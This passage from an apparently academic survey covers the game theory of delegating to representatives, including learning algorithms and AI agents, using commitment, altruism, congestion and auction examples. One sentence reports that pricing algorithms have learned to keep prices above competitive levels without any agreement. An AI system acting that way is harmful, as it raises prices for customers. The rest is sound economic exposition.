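
Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, objected to the restriction to pure strategies. If firms can randomise, the example has three equilibria when 1 percent of reports are wrong:

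| Chance that firm 1 chooses the large output | Firm 1's average payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 |
| 1% | 4.01 |
| 99% | 4.99 |

In the last of these, firm 1 chooses large output 99 percent of the time and moderate output 1 percent of the time. Because reports are right 99 percent of the time, a report of moderate output is equally likely to be right or wrong, which leaves firm 2 indifferent between its two replies. If firm 2 gives way after 49 percent of such reports, firm 1 is indifferent too. As errors become rarer, this equilibrium approaches the first-mover outcome. Turocy found that an equilibrium of this kind exists as long as at least 75 percent of reports are correct.

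Van Damme and Hurkens developed a theory of equilibrium selection that picks the equilibrium close to the first-mover outcome. In *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, Oechssler and Schlag (1997) studied several kinds of learning and imitation and proved that nearly all of them could lead to the equilibrium with no first-mover advantage. The only process that always led to the near-first-mover outcome was one in which a very large population moves continuously towards its best replies, and they consider the information this requires somewhat unrealistic.

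Huck and Müller tried a similar game on 120 economics students in Berlin, with 20 pairs at each level of noise. Players met a new opponent in each of five rounds. This is how many of the 20 first movers chose the equivalent of the large output:

| Wrong reports | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 17 | 17 | 14 | 14 |
| 1% | 13 | 16 | 18 | 17 | 19 |
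| 10% | 7 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 14 |

Noise initially discouraged first movers from committing, but more of them committed as they gained experience, contrary to Bagwell's prediction. Huck and Müller suspect that the players without noise got bored. However, second movers learned the first mover's actual choice after every round, whereas a firm may never find out what was in its rival's contract.

Mixed strategies do not always preserve the first mover's advantage. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extends the positive result to games with many leaders and followers, but the result can fail if the payoffs are related in special ways, such as exact ties. *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment* (Bhaskar, 2009) finds that it fails when the leader must first buy an essential input from a supplier who sets the price.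 This matters for delegation because a principal must also make a deal with someone before it can commit.

A small cost of observing the first move can undermine commitment as much as a small error in observing it. Firm 2 won't pay to check firm 1's output if it already expects the large output, so firm 1 has no reason to produce that much. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, equilibrium payoffs in many standard games are then the same as if the first move were invisible. Commitment regains its value if players are not fully rational and sometimes make mistakes.

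### Rewriting the contract afterwards

Even a visible contract stops working if the parties to it can secretly replace it. In the Cournot market, owner 1 got its manager to produce 1/4, and firm 2 cut back to 1/8. Once firm 2 has settled on 1/8, firm 1's most profitable output is 3/16. Switching to it would raise firm 1's profit from 1/32 to 9/256. The owner could share the extra 1/256 with the manager, so both would gain from replacing the contract. But if firm 2 expects this, it will not cut back, and the firms return to 1/6 each.

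The tough agent in the bargaining game has the same weakness. After a low offer, Player 2 gains $1 if the agent accepts, and can pay the agent slightly more to accept. Player 1 foresees this and makes the low offer. Koçkesen and Ok conclude that delegation in their framework cannot commit anyone if renegotiation is free at every point and the principal and agent have the same information, whether or not outsiders can see the contract.

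The cost of writing a new contract can help the principal. If a new contract costs as much as the first one did, and that is at least $1, Player 2 gains nothing by renegotiating and the threat can survive. Koçkesen and Ok also cite work by Mathias Dewatripont and by Bernard Caillaud and colleagues on principals and agents who have different information when they sign. In that case, a public contract may keep some of its effect even if the principal and agent can renegotiate before the game starts.

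### Preferences that nobody chose

Economists have asked a similar question about evolution. In a line of research that Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari pioneered in 1992, people act on whatever preferences they have, and the preferences that lead to higher material payoffs, such as more food or money, become more common. Material payoffs correspond to the true objective, preferences correspond to the assigned one, and selection takes the place of the principal.

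Heifetz and colleagues proved that in almost every game, and for almost every family of distortions of a player's payoffs, some degree of distortion benefits the player because of how opponents respond. Selection that favours higher payoffs will therefore not eliminate these distortions. The Cournot market shows why the result is general. If firm 1 raises its output from 1/6 by a small amount d and firm 2 does not react, firm 1 loses only d², because it starts from its best reply, where small changes barely affect profit. But firm 2 cuts its own output by d/2, which is worth d/12 + d²/2 to firm 1. With d = 0.01, the loss is 0.0001 and the gain is about 0.0009.

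This reasoning holds only if opponents can detect the distortion and players can adjust their actions by small amounts. In the Temptation Game, a bonus of less than 1 would change nothing. The theorem also does not establish how much distortion is best, or whether anyone other than the distorted player gains.

In 2007, Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya studied what happens as preferences become harder to see. In their model, members of a large population meet in random pairs to play a symmetric game. Any preferences can arise, and each player observes the opponent's preferences with probability p.

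If p = 1, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that the population could not do better by all playing some other strategy. Suppose everyone in the hunters' game hunts hares. A few newcomers who hunt hares with everyone else but deer with each other would get 1 in most encounters and 2 among themselves, so their numbers would grow. If p = 0, the newcomers cannot recognise each other, and anyone who hunts deer almost always meets a hare hunter and gets nothing. A stable outcome must then be a Nash equilibrium. Every strict equilibrium, in which each player would lose by deviating alone, is stable even if inefficient.

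Visible preferences lead to efficiency here, even though visible contracts put the Cournot owners in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The outcomes differ because the owners could choose only how much weight to put on revenue, while this population can develop preferences that depend on the opponent.

For outcomes in pure strategies, both conclusions largely hold when p is close to 1 or close to 0. The exception is that some inefficient strict equilibria become unstable as soon as p is above 0. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, traces this to the assumption that a player who sees anything about the opponent's preferences sees them perfectly. If players instead receive an almost uninformative signal, every strict equilibrium is stable, no matter how often they receive it.

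### Making an instruction believable

When the law requires a contract to be disclosed, the other side can see its terms, at least as they stood on the date of disclosure. This may explain why Bloomfield found the predicted pattern of pay only after disclosure became compulsory. Disclosure does not prevent a later side deal, so the instruction must also be hard to change. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes an agent with irreversible instructions as a commitment device, and gives salespeople, lawyers and athletes' agents as examples. An agent in a closed-door negotiation may be unable to receive new instructions.

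Reputation can work even if nobody sees the contract, as long as rivals see what the representative did. Suppose the two Cournot firms meet every year, and firm 2 keeps its output low only as long as firm 1 has always produced 1/4. If owner 1 secretly switched to 3/16, it would earn an extra 1/256 that year. From then on, each firm would produce 1/6, and owner 1 would earn 1/36 a year instead of 1/32, a loss of 1/288 a year. Keeping to the contract is worthwhile if owner 1 values next year's profit at more than about 53 percent of this year's. An owner who expects to leave the market soon has much less reason to keep to it.

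With software, a principal can use a more direct method and let others read the program that will act for it. The robot in the Temptation Game would be easy to check, since its bonus for refraining is a single number. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) note that people can in principle choose an AI agent's preferences much more freely than a human agent's, and that AI agents might base their play on each other's source code. They warn that this freedom could start a race to the bottom in which bargaining agents destroy the gains they are supposed to divide.

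But today's AI agents run on neural networks with hundreds of billions of parameters, and even their developers cannot be sure what the agents are optimising. Inspecting one would be expensive and would give a rival a noisy signal, which combines Bagwell's problem with that of a follower who has to pay to look. As Hadfield and Koh point out, companies can also change a model's behaviour with filters and with standing instructions that users generally cannot see. A rival who had examined the model would still need to know what its owner had added, and whether the owner could change those additions before the agent acted.

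## Can representatives told to care about others make everyone better off?

Suppose that every principal can see the others' instructions and that nobody can change them afterwards. The principals could then tell their representatives to value the other side's payoff as well as their own. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a natural test, because selfish representatives do so badly in it:

| True objectives | Cooperate | Defect |
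|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let each representative maximise its own principal's payoff plus b times the other principal's payoff.

- Against a defector, cooperating is worth 0 + 5b and defecting is worth 1 + b. The representative cooperates if b is at least 1/4.
- Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3b and defecting is worth 5. The representative cooperates if b is at least 2/3.

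So it takes less altruism to cooperate with a defector than with a cooperator. Giving in to a defector costs a principal 1 and gives the other side 4, while sparing a cooperator costs 2 and gives the other side 3. If both representatives have the same b, this is what happens:

| Weight on the other's payoff | What the representatives do | True payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | Both defect | 1, 1 |
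| Between 1/4 and 2/3 | One cooperates and the other defects | 0, 5 or 5, 0 |
| Above 2/3 | Both cooperate | 3, 3 |

In the middle range, altruism raises the total from 2 to 5, but one principal ends up with less than the default payoff of 1. The representatives could also randomise. With b = 1/2, in one equilibrium each cooperates two thirds of the time and each principal averages about 2.56. But the instruction doesn't specify which of the three equilibria to play.

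If both principals choose b = 1, each gets 3. Yet neither would choose it alone. A selfish representative always defects, while one with b = 1 cooperates anyway, so its principal would get 0 instead of 1. If the other principal has already chosen b = 1, staying selfish yields 5 and choosing b = 1 yields 3. The choice of instructions is therefore another Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs.

An owner whose firm competes on price could gain by telling its manager to price less aggressively, even without an agreement, because the rival's manager responded by raising its own price. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish representative defects whatever the other representative does, so the other's kindness doesn't change its action.

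### Cooperating only with cooperators

Sen's remedy, which dates from 1974, is to make each representative prefer cooperating only with a cooperator, and Raub (1990), in *A General Game-Theoretic Model of Preference Adaptations in Problematic Social Situations*, built a general model around it. Sen's term for such preferences is Assurance Game preferences. A principal can create them by taking 3 points from its representative whenever it defects against a cooperator:

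| Assigned objectives | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Defect** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is now much like the hunters' game, because mutual defection is still an equilibrium but both representatives prefer mutual cooperation. If only one principal gives the instruction, that principal still gets 1, because its representative defects against a selfish one. The instruction has an effect only if the other representative's preferences have also changed, even though it doesn't mention the other principal's instruction.

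The principals still have to trust their representatives to choose the better equilibrium. With a penalty of 3, a representative cooperates only if it thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to cooperate. With a penalty of 11, a 10 percent chance is enough. A larger penalty therefore makes it easier for two such representatives to start cooperating. But a larger penalty is dangerous if they can't see each other's preferences clearly, because a representative that cooperates on a 10 percent chance will usually meet a defector.

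Raub extended the idea to many players and fairly general games. When everyone adopts a generalised form of these preferences, nobody can gain more than a small amount by adopting different ones. Oesterheld and Conitzer regard this as an early relative of programs that cooperate provided the other program does, with utility functions as the programming language. They also point out that Raub assumes the players know the game's default outcome, which they may not if the game has several equilibria.

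No value of b produces Assurance Game preferences in this dilemma, since b would have to be both at least 2/3 and at most 1/4. In other dilemmas, plain altruism is enough. Suppose the payoffs are 4, 3, 2 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A representative with b = 1/2 then values cooperating with a cooperator at 4.5 and defecting at 4. Against a defector, it values cooperating at 2 and defecting at 3. It cooperates only with cooperators, so a principal can safely give the instruction first. In general, some value of b works this way if a player gains less by defecting against a cooperator than it loses by cooperating with a defector. The gain is 1 and the loss is 2 in this example, while in the original dilemma the gain is 2 and the loss is 1.

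A dislike of unequal outcomes also works in the original dilemma. Suppose a representative subtracts 0.5 for every point by which its principal is ahead. Exploiting a cooperator is then worth 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, less than the 3 it gets by cooperating. Against a defector it still defects, because defecting gives both sides 1, so there is no penalty, while cooperating would give its principal 0. Any penalty above 0.4 per point has the same effect.

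### What public contracts can achieve

Assurance Game preferences reward a representative according to what both sides do. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, proved that if contracts with this feature are common knowledge, every Pareto-optimal outcome of a game can become the unique subgame perfect equilibrium of the game with delegation. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no change could help one principal without hurting another.

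The outcome must also give each principal at least as much as it could secure without the others' help. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, (0, 5) is Pareto-optimal, but the principal who gets 0 could order its representative to defect and be sure of at least 1. Both principals prefer (3, 3) to the default, so contracts can support it.

Polo and Tedeschi's *Equilibrium and Renegotiation in Delegation Games* extends the theorem and explains why it holds. In equilibrium, each owner in effect moves first against the rival's manager and chooses the best outcome that this manager's replies allow. Contracts based only on profit and revenue can't change how strongly a manager reacts to the rival's output, so in the Cournot market only one pair of outputs satisfies both owners, the familiar 1/5 each. If contracts can also depend on the rival's profit, owners can choose how strongly their managers react, and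 many more outcomes become possible.

Take the same market, with a price of 1 − Q and a true cost of 1/2. Suppose both owners tell their managers that each unit costs 1 and that they should put a weight of −3 on the rival's profit. Manager 1 then maximises

(1 − Q − 1)q₁ − 3(1/2 − Q)q₂,

and the best reply works out as q₁ = q₂. Such a manager matches whatever the rival produces. Owner 1 therefore earns (1/2 − 2q)q if its own manager produces q, which is highest at q = 1/8. Owner 2 reasons the same way, and each firm earns 1/32, as much as if they had formed a cartel.

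Now suppose the owners tell their managers that a unit costs only 0.08 and that they should put a weight of +5/6 on the rival's profit. Each firm produces 0.24 and earns 0.0048. Neither owner can earn more by changing only its own contract.

| Cost managers are told | Weight on rival's profit | Output per firm | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (the default) | 0 | 0.167 | 0.0278 |
| 1 | −3 | 0.125 | 0.0313 |
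| 0.08 | +5/6 | 0.240 | 0.0048 |

The owners do best with managers who hate the rival firm and worst with managers who care about it. Each owner is concerned with how the rival's manager will react if the owner's firm produces more. Spiteful managers respond by producing more themselves, which discourages expansion, while the sympathetic managers in the last row produce less.

Under the spiteful contracts, however, each manager matches the other's output, so any pair of equal outputs is an equilibrium, and the owners earn the cartel profit only if the managers settle at 1/8. Fershtman and colleagues prove that contracts exist that leave only the intended outcome, but owners must still arrive at those contracts instead of others that are also in equilibrium. Polo and Tedeschi prove that every outcome that gives each principal at least what it can secure alone, including outcomes that are bad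 for everyone, is an equilibrium for some pair of contracts. They say that earlier models had a single equilibrium only because they allowed so few kinds of contract.

These theorems also need strong conditions. Polo and Tedeschi's model has two principals with one representative each. Everyone knows everyone's preferences, and the contracts become public before the representatives act. Pay can depend on the actions of both representatives, which a court can verify.

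Secret renegotiation would normally undo the contracts, but Polo and Tedeschi found that contracts can survive it if side payments waste some money and larger payments waste more. The principals can then make the representative's pay change sharply at the intended outcome, so that persuading the representative to do anything else costs more than it gains. Even a very small waste is enough to protect every equilibrium that public contracts could support.

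"Everyone" in these results means the principals, not the firms' customers. When the two firms each cut their output from 1/6 to 1/8, their customers' gain falls from 0.056 to 0.031.

### How much altruism does it take?

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, measure how far players' interests are from the common good. They add α times the total payoff of all players to each player's own payoff. The selfishness level is the smallest α at which some pure-strategy Nash equilibrium achieves the highest possible total. (More exactly, it is the lower limit of the values of α that work.)

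The selfishness level is easy to calculate in many games. If only one outcome has the highest total, we take each way one player could gain by deviating from it and divide that player's gain by the fall in the total. The selfishness level is the largest of these ratios. In our Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator gains 5 − 3 = 2, and the total falls from 6 to 5, so the selfishness level is 2/1 = 2.

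This matches the threshold we found earlier. With α = 2, a representative maximises its own principal's payoff plus twice the total, which is three times its own principal's payoff plus twice the other's. Dividing by 3 gives a weight of 2/3 on the other's payoff. In general, this weight is b = α/(1 + α).

Whether a larger group needs more altruism depends on how the benefits of cooperation are shared. Suppose cooperating costs a player 1 and gives every other player 2. The selfishness level is 1 with two players but 1/19 with eleven, because each act of cooperation helps ten people. In a public goods game, by contrast, players pay into a pot, an organiser doubles it, and everyone gets an equal share. The level is 0.5 with four players and 0.9 with twenty, because contributors get back less of their own money as the group grows. Apt and Schäfer note that experimenters have also found more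 free riding in larger groups, and less when the organiser multiplies the pot by a larger number.

The selfishness level of Cournot competition is infinite, which means that managers would have to value the rival's profit exactly as much as their own to reach the highest joint profit. But if both managers in our market put a weight of only 1/2 on the rival's profit, each firm produces 1/7 and earns 0.0306, which achieves about 82 percent of the possible improvement over the default. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, an owner who gave its manager this weight when the other did not would lose, because its profit would fall from 0.0278 to 0.0200 while the rival's rose to 0.0400.

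A low selfishness level doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. The hunters' game has a level of 0, since hunting the deer together is already an equilibrium, but the hunters may still end up hunting hares.

Adding up payoffs is also a problem in itself. Apt and Schäfer's measure stays the same if we multiply everyone's payoffs by the same positive number, but doubling only principal 2's payoffs would change it, even though principal 2's preferences would be the same. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the total would then be 3 + 6 = 9 for mutual cooperation and 0 + 10 = 10 when principal 2 exploits principal 1. If principal 1's representative maximised the total, it would let principal 1 be exploited. Principals who want altruistic representatives must therefore agree on how to compare their payoffs. Assurance Game preferences avoid this difficulty because they depend only on how each principal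 ranks its own outcomes.

### When altruism makes things worse

In a congestion game, players choose among roads, computers or other resources that get slower as more players use them. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014), in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*, give an example with three drivers and six roads. In the fully altruistic version, a main road (H) takes 2 minutes for each car on it, so two cars each need 4 minutes. A side street (G) takes 1 minute for each car on it. Each driver has two possible routes:

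| Driver | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | H0, G0 | H1, H2, G1 |
| 2 | H1, G1 | H0, H2, G2 |
| 3 | H2, G2 | H0, H1, G0 |

If everyone takes the short route, nobody shares a road. Each trip takes 2 + 1 = 3 minutes, and the total is 9. If everyone takes the long route, every main road has two cars. Each trip takes 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 minutes, and the total is 27.

Selfish drivers never get stuck in the second situation, because the short route is faster for each of them whatever the others do. Their only equilibrium is therefore the best possible outcome.

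Now suppose all three drivers want to minimise the total, and all are taking the long route. If driver 1 switches, their own trip falls from 9 minutes to 8, but driver 3's rises from 9 to 10. The total is still 27, so driver 1 has no reason to switch, and neither do the others. Three perfect altruists can therefore stay on the long route and take three times as long as three selfish drivers would.

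This equilibrium is fragile, because a driver who switched for no reason would do no harm, and the others would then want to follow. A small change to the roads makes it robust. If side streets take 1.5 minutes per car, a lone switch shortens driver 1's trip by half a minute but lengthens driver 3's by a minute and a half. The altruists now have a reason to stay on the long route, even though the total is then 28.5 minutes instead of 10.5. The short route is still always faster for a selfish driver.

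The altruists are stuck because each considers only their own switch, even though two switching together would reduce the total. Chen and colleagues explain that a change of route can affect many people, so altruists have more reasons to keep their current routes. This creates additional equilibria, which may be good or bad.

Their general results show both effects. The price of anarchy is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. Let b again be the weight that every player puts on the others' costs. For congestion games in which delays rise in a straight line with traffic, the price of anarchy can be as high as

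(5 + 4b) / (2 + b),

a bound that Caragiannis and colleagues first proved. It rises from 2.5 for selfish players to 3 for complete altruists. But Chen and colleagues also proved that the best equilibrium costs at most 2/(1 + b) times the minimum. This limit falls from 2 to 1, so complete altruists always have a perfect equilibrium available.

Altruism is safer when each driver is a tiny part of the traffic. Total travel time in the worst equilibrium is then at most 4/(3 + 2b − b²) times the minimum, a factor that falls from 4/3 to 1 as b rises from 0 to 1. This bound assumes that all drivers are equally altruistic. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, note that a mixture of altruistic and selfish drivers can cause more congestion on some networks than selfish drivers alone. So they look for conditions that guarantee an improvement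 on networks built by joining roads end to end or side by side.

### Programs that learn to care

Researchers have also given social preferences to programs that learn from rewards. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) cites earlier work in which prosocial learners solved general versions of the hunters' game better than selfish ones. This may be because a selfish hunter goes for the deer only if the other does so at least half the time, while a prosocial hunter, who values both payoffs equally, does so if the other hunts deer at least a quarter of the time. Two learners who begin by choosing at random are therefore more likely to end up with the deer if they are prosocial. A prosocial hunter still chooses hares if the other always does, so this kind of altruism is hard to exploit.

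*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) combines concern for others with concern for fairness and tests learners in two multi-step games. Combining them makes sense because, in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, altruism alone left a representative open to exploitation, while a dislike of unequal outcomes did not.

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) has learners agree to exchange a fixed share of their rewards instead of changing what they care about. The "self-interest level" is the largest share each can keep while still resolving the dilemma. In our Prisoner's Dilemma it is 60 percent. A learner that keeps 60 percent of its own reward and receives 40 percent of the other's gets 3 if both cooperate, and also gets 3 (60 percent of 5) if it defects against a cooperator. We can calculate the level directly for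 simple games like this one. For games in which actions change the situation players face later, the paper estimates it by experiment, starting with learners trained only on their own rewards, which commonly end up with poor results for the group.

Sharing rewards and caring about others both require a learner to know what the others receive, and *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* looks for ways to do without this information. If a representative has to rely on what the other principal reports, that principal has a reason to exaggerate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a representative with b = 1/5 normally defects. But if principal 2 can convince it that principal 2's payoffs are all 30 percent higher than they are, it will cooperate even with a defector, and principal 2 will get 5 instead of 1.

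## What happens when the representatives are learning algorithms?

A secret instruction achieved nothing in the Temptation Game, because Player 2 chose only once and could not react to it. If two programs instead play the game thousands of times and adjust to the results, neither needs to see the other's instructions. If Player 1's robot keeps refraining, the program that controls access will learn that free access gives a higher payoff, whatever made the robot refrain. A principal can therefore influence the other side by entering false information into its own software, without telling anyone.

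### Learning from regret

Many learning programs work by minimising regret. Regret is how much more a program would have earned by sticking to the best single action in every round, given what the other players did. Suppose a program has played the hunters' game for 100 rounds, and the other hunter went for the deer in 60 of them. Always hunting the deer would have earned 120, and always hunting hares would have earned 100. If the program earned 110, its regret is 10, or 0.1 per round. A program minimises regret if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero as play continues.

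One common method, multiplicative weights, gives each action a weight and plays actions with probabilities proportional to their weights. After each round, it raises the weights of actions that did well, or would have done well, relative to the others. Kolumbus and Nisan cite studies of large advertising auctions where the bids were consistent with this kind of learning.

The calculation of regret treats the other hunter's 60 deer hunts as fixed. But the other hunter might have gone for the deer more often if the program had done so from the start. These programs never reward or punish another program to change what it does. A user who understands how the other program learns can make up for this, but only through the information they enter.

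In Kolumbus and Nisan's model, users enter their parameters before play begins, and each user's true payoff is the average over all rounds. They call a game manipulation-free if every user telling the truth is a Nash equilibrium of the instruction game.

To choose an entry, a user has to predict where the programs will end up. The programs' choices may never settle down, but their long-run frequencies approach a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which no player could have done better on average with one fixed action. All regret-minimising programs lead to the same equilibrium if the game has only one, but if it has several, some will swing back and forth between them forever. Kolumbus and Nisan therefore concentrate on three classes of games in which the long-run average is predictable.

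### When lying helps both users

Here is a version of their first example:

| True payoffs | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 3 | 3, 4 |
| **Bottom** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |

Bottom strictly dominates Top. If both users tell the truth, the row program learns to play Bottom, the column program learns to reply with Left, and each user gets 2.

Now suppose the row user claims that Top and Left together are worth 5 to them instead of 1. The row program now does better with Top against Left, but still does better with Bottom against Right. The column program does better with Right against Top and with Left against Bottom, so the two programs keep cycling through the four outcomes.

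In the long run, the column program plays Left a quarter of the time, which makes both rows worth 3.5 under the row program's false payoffs. The row program plays each row half the time, which makes both columns worth 2.5 to the column program. Under the row user's true payoffs, Top is worth 2.5 and Bottom 3.5, so the row user averages 3.

A bigger lie works even better. If the row user claims an enormous payoff for Top and Left, Top becomes attractive to the row program even when the column program rarely plays Left. The column program therefore ends up almost never playing Left, and the row user's payoff approaches 3.5.

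The column user can respond by claiming that the outcome Top, Left is worth almost 4 to them instead of 3. Left then looks nearly as good as Right against Top, and the two columns look equally good only if the row program plays Top almost all the time.

| Row user's claim for Top and Left | Column user's claim | True payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | 3 (true) | 2, 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 3, 2.5 |
| Very large | 3 | About 3.5, 2.5 |
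| Very large | Just below 4 | About 3, 4 |

In the last row, neither user can gain more than a tiny amount by changing their report, and both are better off than if they had told the truth. Their payoffs are the same as if the row user committed to Top and the column user gave the best reply.

Kolumbus and Nisan's Theorem 1 generalises the example. If one player has a dominant action and the first-mover outcome differs from the truthful equilibrium, that player gains by misreporting, as long as the software accepts a wide enough range of reports. In the proof, the user enters payoffs that make the first-mover action dominant. The user's program learns to play that action, and the other program learns the best reply. The theorem also covers every game that can be solved completely by eliminating dominated actions, if some player would earn more by moving first. In the Temptation Game, for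 example, Player 1 could tell a learning program that grabbing is harmful and end up with 4 instead of 1.

The row user has to keep the false report in place. If the user entered the truth once the column program had settled on Right, the user would collect 4 per round, but only until the column program learned to play Left again.

### When it hurts them, or changes nothing

Both users usually lose in Cournot competition. A firm that understates its cost to its program makes the program produce more, much as a sales bonus did with a manager. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that, with two firms, linear demand and constant unit costs, total output in the equilibrium of the instruction game is at least as high as with truthful reports. If both firms stay in the market, neither earns more than it would if both told the truth. But a firm with much lower costs than its rival can sometimes drive the rival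 out by understating them far enough, and it then earns at least as much as it would with truthful reports.

Their third class consists of games with two actions each and directly opposed interests, such as matching pennies, in which one player wants the two coins to match and the other wants them to differ. In this variant, the row player wants to match:

| True payoffs | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
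| **Top** | 2, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Bottom** | −1, 3 | 1, −1 |

When the users report truthfully, the row program plays Top two thirds of the time and the column program plays Left two fifths of the time. The row user averages a payoff of 1/5 and the column user 1/3. In a simulation of 50,000 rounds with multiplicative weights, the programs' choices kept cycling, but overall they played Top 66.5 percent of the time and Left 40.5 percent of the time, close to the prediction.

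Suppose the row user now claims that the combination of Top and Left is worth only 1 instead of 2. The row program still plays Top two thirds of the time, because that frequency makes the column program's two options equally good. The column program now has to play Left half the time to make the row program's options equally good under the false payoffs. This benefits the row user, because their program usually plays Top and the combination is really worth 2. Their payoff rises from 1/5 to 1/3, while the column user still gets 1/3.

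The column user can gain in the same way. If they alone claim that Bottom and Left are worth 1 instead of 3, they get 2/5. If both users tell these lies, they get 1/4 and 1/2, which is better for both than telling the truth. But each would then want to change their report again. In equilibrium, the row user claims 3 instead of 2, the column user claims 1/3 instead of 3, and their payoffs are back to 1/5 and 1/3.

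By Theorem 4, equilibrium misreporting in games of this class always gives both users exactly what truthful reporting would have. Truthful reporting is itself an equilibrium only if the programs' frequencies would stay the same after the players swapped roles. Ordinary matching pennies meets this condition, since both programs play each side half the time.

### Auctions that change places

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. People who bid for themselves can't do better than bidding what the item is worth to them, because their bid affects whether they win but not what they pay. In a first-price auction, winners pay their own bids, so people have a reason to bid less than the item is worth to them. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, found that when users instead report their values to learning algorithms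 that bid repeatedly for them, users gain from misreporting in second-price auctions but not in first-price ones.

Suppose two users value an item at 1 and 0.5 and report these values truthfully to their bidding programs. In a second-price auction, the first user's program soon learns to bid above 0.5 and wins every time. The second program then earns nothing whatever it bids, so it has nothing more to learn from. It keeps bidding across the range from 0 to 0.5, somewhat favoring high bids because of a few early wins. The first user therefore pays only about 0.27 on average.

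This gives a user with a lower value a reason to exaggerate. Suppose a user who values the item at 0.4 faces a rival who truthfully reports 0.5:

| Report to the program | Second-price auction | First-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (true) | Loses and gets 0 | Loses and gets 0 |
| 1 | Wins, pays about 0.27 and gains 0.13 | Wins, pays about 0.50 and loses 0.10 |

In the second-price auction, the item now goes to the user who values it less. The other user could win it back by reporting much more than 1, but would then pay an average of at least 0.5, its full value to them. Kolumbus and Nisan find many equilibria in which one user exaggerates as much as possible, and no natural way to predict which equilibrium users would reach or how much the seller would earn.

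In a first-price auction, both programs keep getting useful feedback. If the winning program bids 0.7 against a rival that never bids above 0.5, a bid of 0.51 would have been more profitable, so it learns to bid less. If it drops below 0.5, the rival can win at a profit and learns to bid more. Both end up bidding close to 0.5. The user with the higher value wins and pays about the other's reported value. For the users, this works like a second-price auction, so they should report their values truthfully.

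The proof assumes that the pattern of bids settles down and the programs rarely choose bids that have clearly done worse on average than others. Regret-minimising programs that don't meet these assumptions could keep prices low. For example, if two users value the item at 1, their programs could cycle together through bids of 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73 and split the wins. Each would average about 0.271 per auction, while the best fixed bid would earn about 0.27, so neither program would have any regret. The seller would receive an average of 0.46 instead of about 1.

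The second-price result also depends on how the programs start. Feng and colleagues had shown earlier that programs do learn to bid the values they received if they first bid at random for long enough. Hadfield and Koh describe a similar explanation for why pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement, as several studies have found. Abada and Lambin suggest that this happens because the algorithms explore too little.

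Users can also gain by misreporting their values in first-price auctions with more than one prize. Kolumbus and Nisan simulated an auction for two advertising slots, one of which drew twice as many clicks as the other. Both users valued a click at 1. With truthful reports, each earned about 0.52 and the auctioneer received 31 percent of the total value. In the equilibrium of the instruction game, one user reports an extremely high value and earns about 0.83, while the other reports 0.54 and earns 0.50. The auctioneer's share falls to 11 percent.

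Each user would rather be the one who exaggerates, but if both do it, both lose money. Kolumbus and Nisan expect smaller losses for sellers in real advertising auctions, which have many bidders with varying values.

### When both sides use the same provider

In the cases so far, each user has had a separate program. In practice, advertisers often set budgets and goals and leave the bidding to a platform that also bids for other advertisers, including some who want the same ad space. Many people and software agents likewise rely on a few language models for advice. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game between providers. Clients meet at random, follow their provider's instructions, and don't know who advises the other side. Each provider tries to maximise its own clients' total payoff.

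If each provider advises clients on only one side, such as buyers or sellers, the equilibria are those of the original game. New equilibria can appear only when a provider has clients on both sides.

Their main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two cooperators get −2 each and two defectors get −4 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator −5. One provider advises 90 percent of the clients on each side, and a second advises the other 10 percent. In the only equilibrium, the large provider tells everyone to cooperate and the small one tells everyone to defect. The average payoffs are:

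- large provider's clients: 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−5) = −2.3
- small provider's clients: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4

Everyone does better than the −4 they would get if all clients defected. The large provider chooses cooperation because a client who defected would be exploiting another of the provider's clients nine times out of ten. The provider therefore acts much like a representative that cares about the other side, even though no client asked for that.

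But a single client of the large provider could raise their average from −2.3 to −0.4 by ignoring the advice or switching to the small provider. If enough clients did so, the large provider would no longer have a reason to recommend cooperation. Shaki and colleagues assume that clients follow the advice and that each provider's share stays fixed, and leave switching for later work. They present the model as a possible future, not as a description of how today's language models choose their advice.

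A large share of the clients can be an advantage. In a game with three roles, where those who choose the majority action split a prize, the larger of two providers always does better for its clients. In another game, where a prize goes to groups of exactly four who choose the same action, a provider with 40 percent of the clients earns them an average of 12.25, compared with 9.998 for one with 50 percent and 0 for one with 10 percent.

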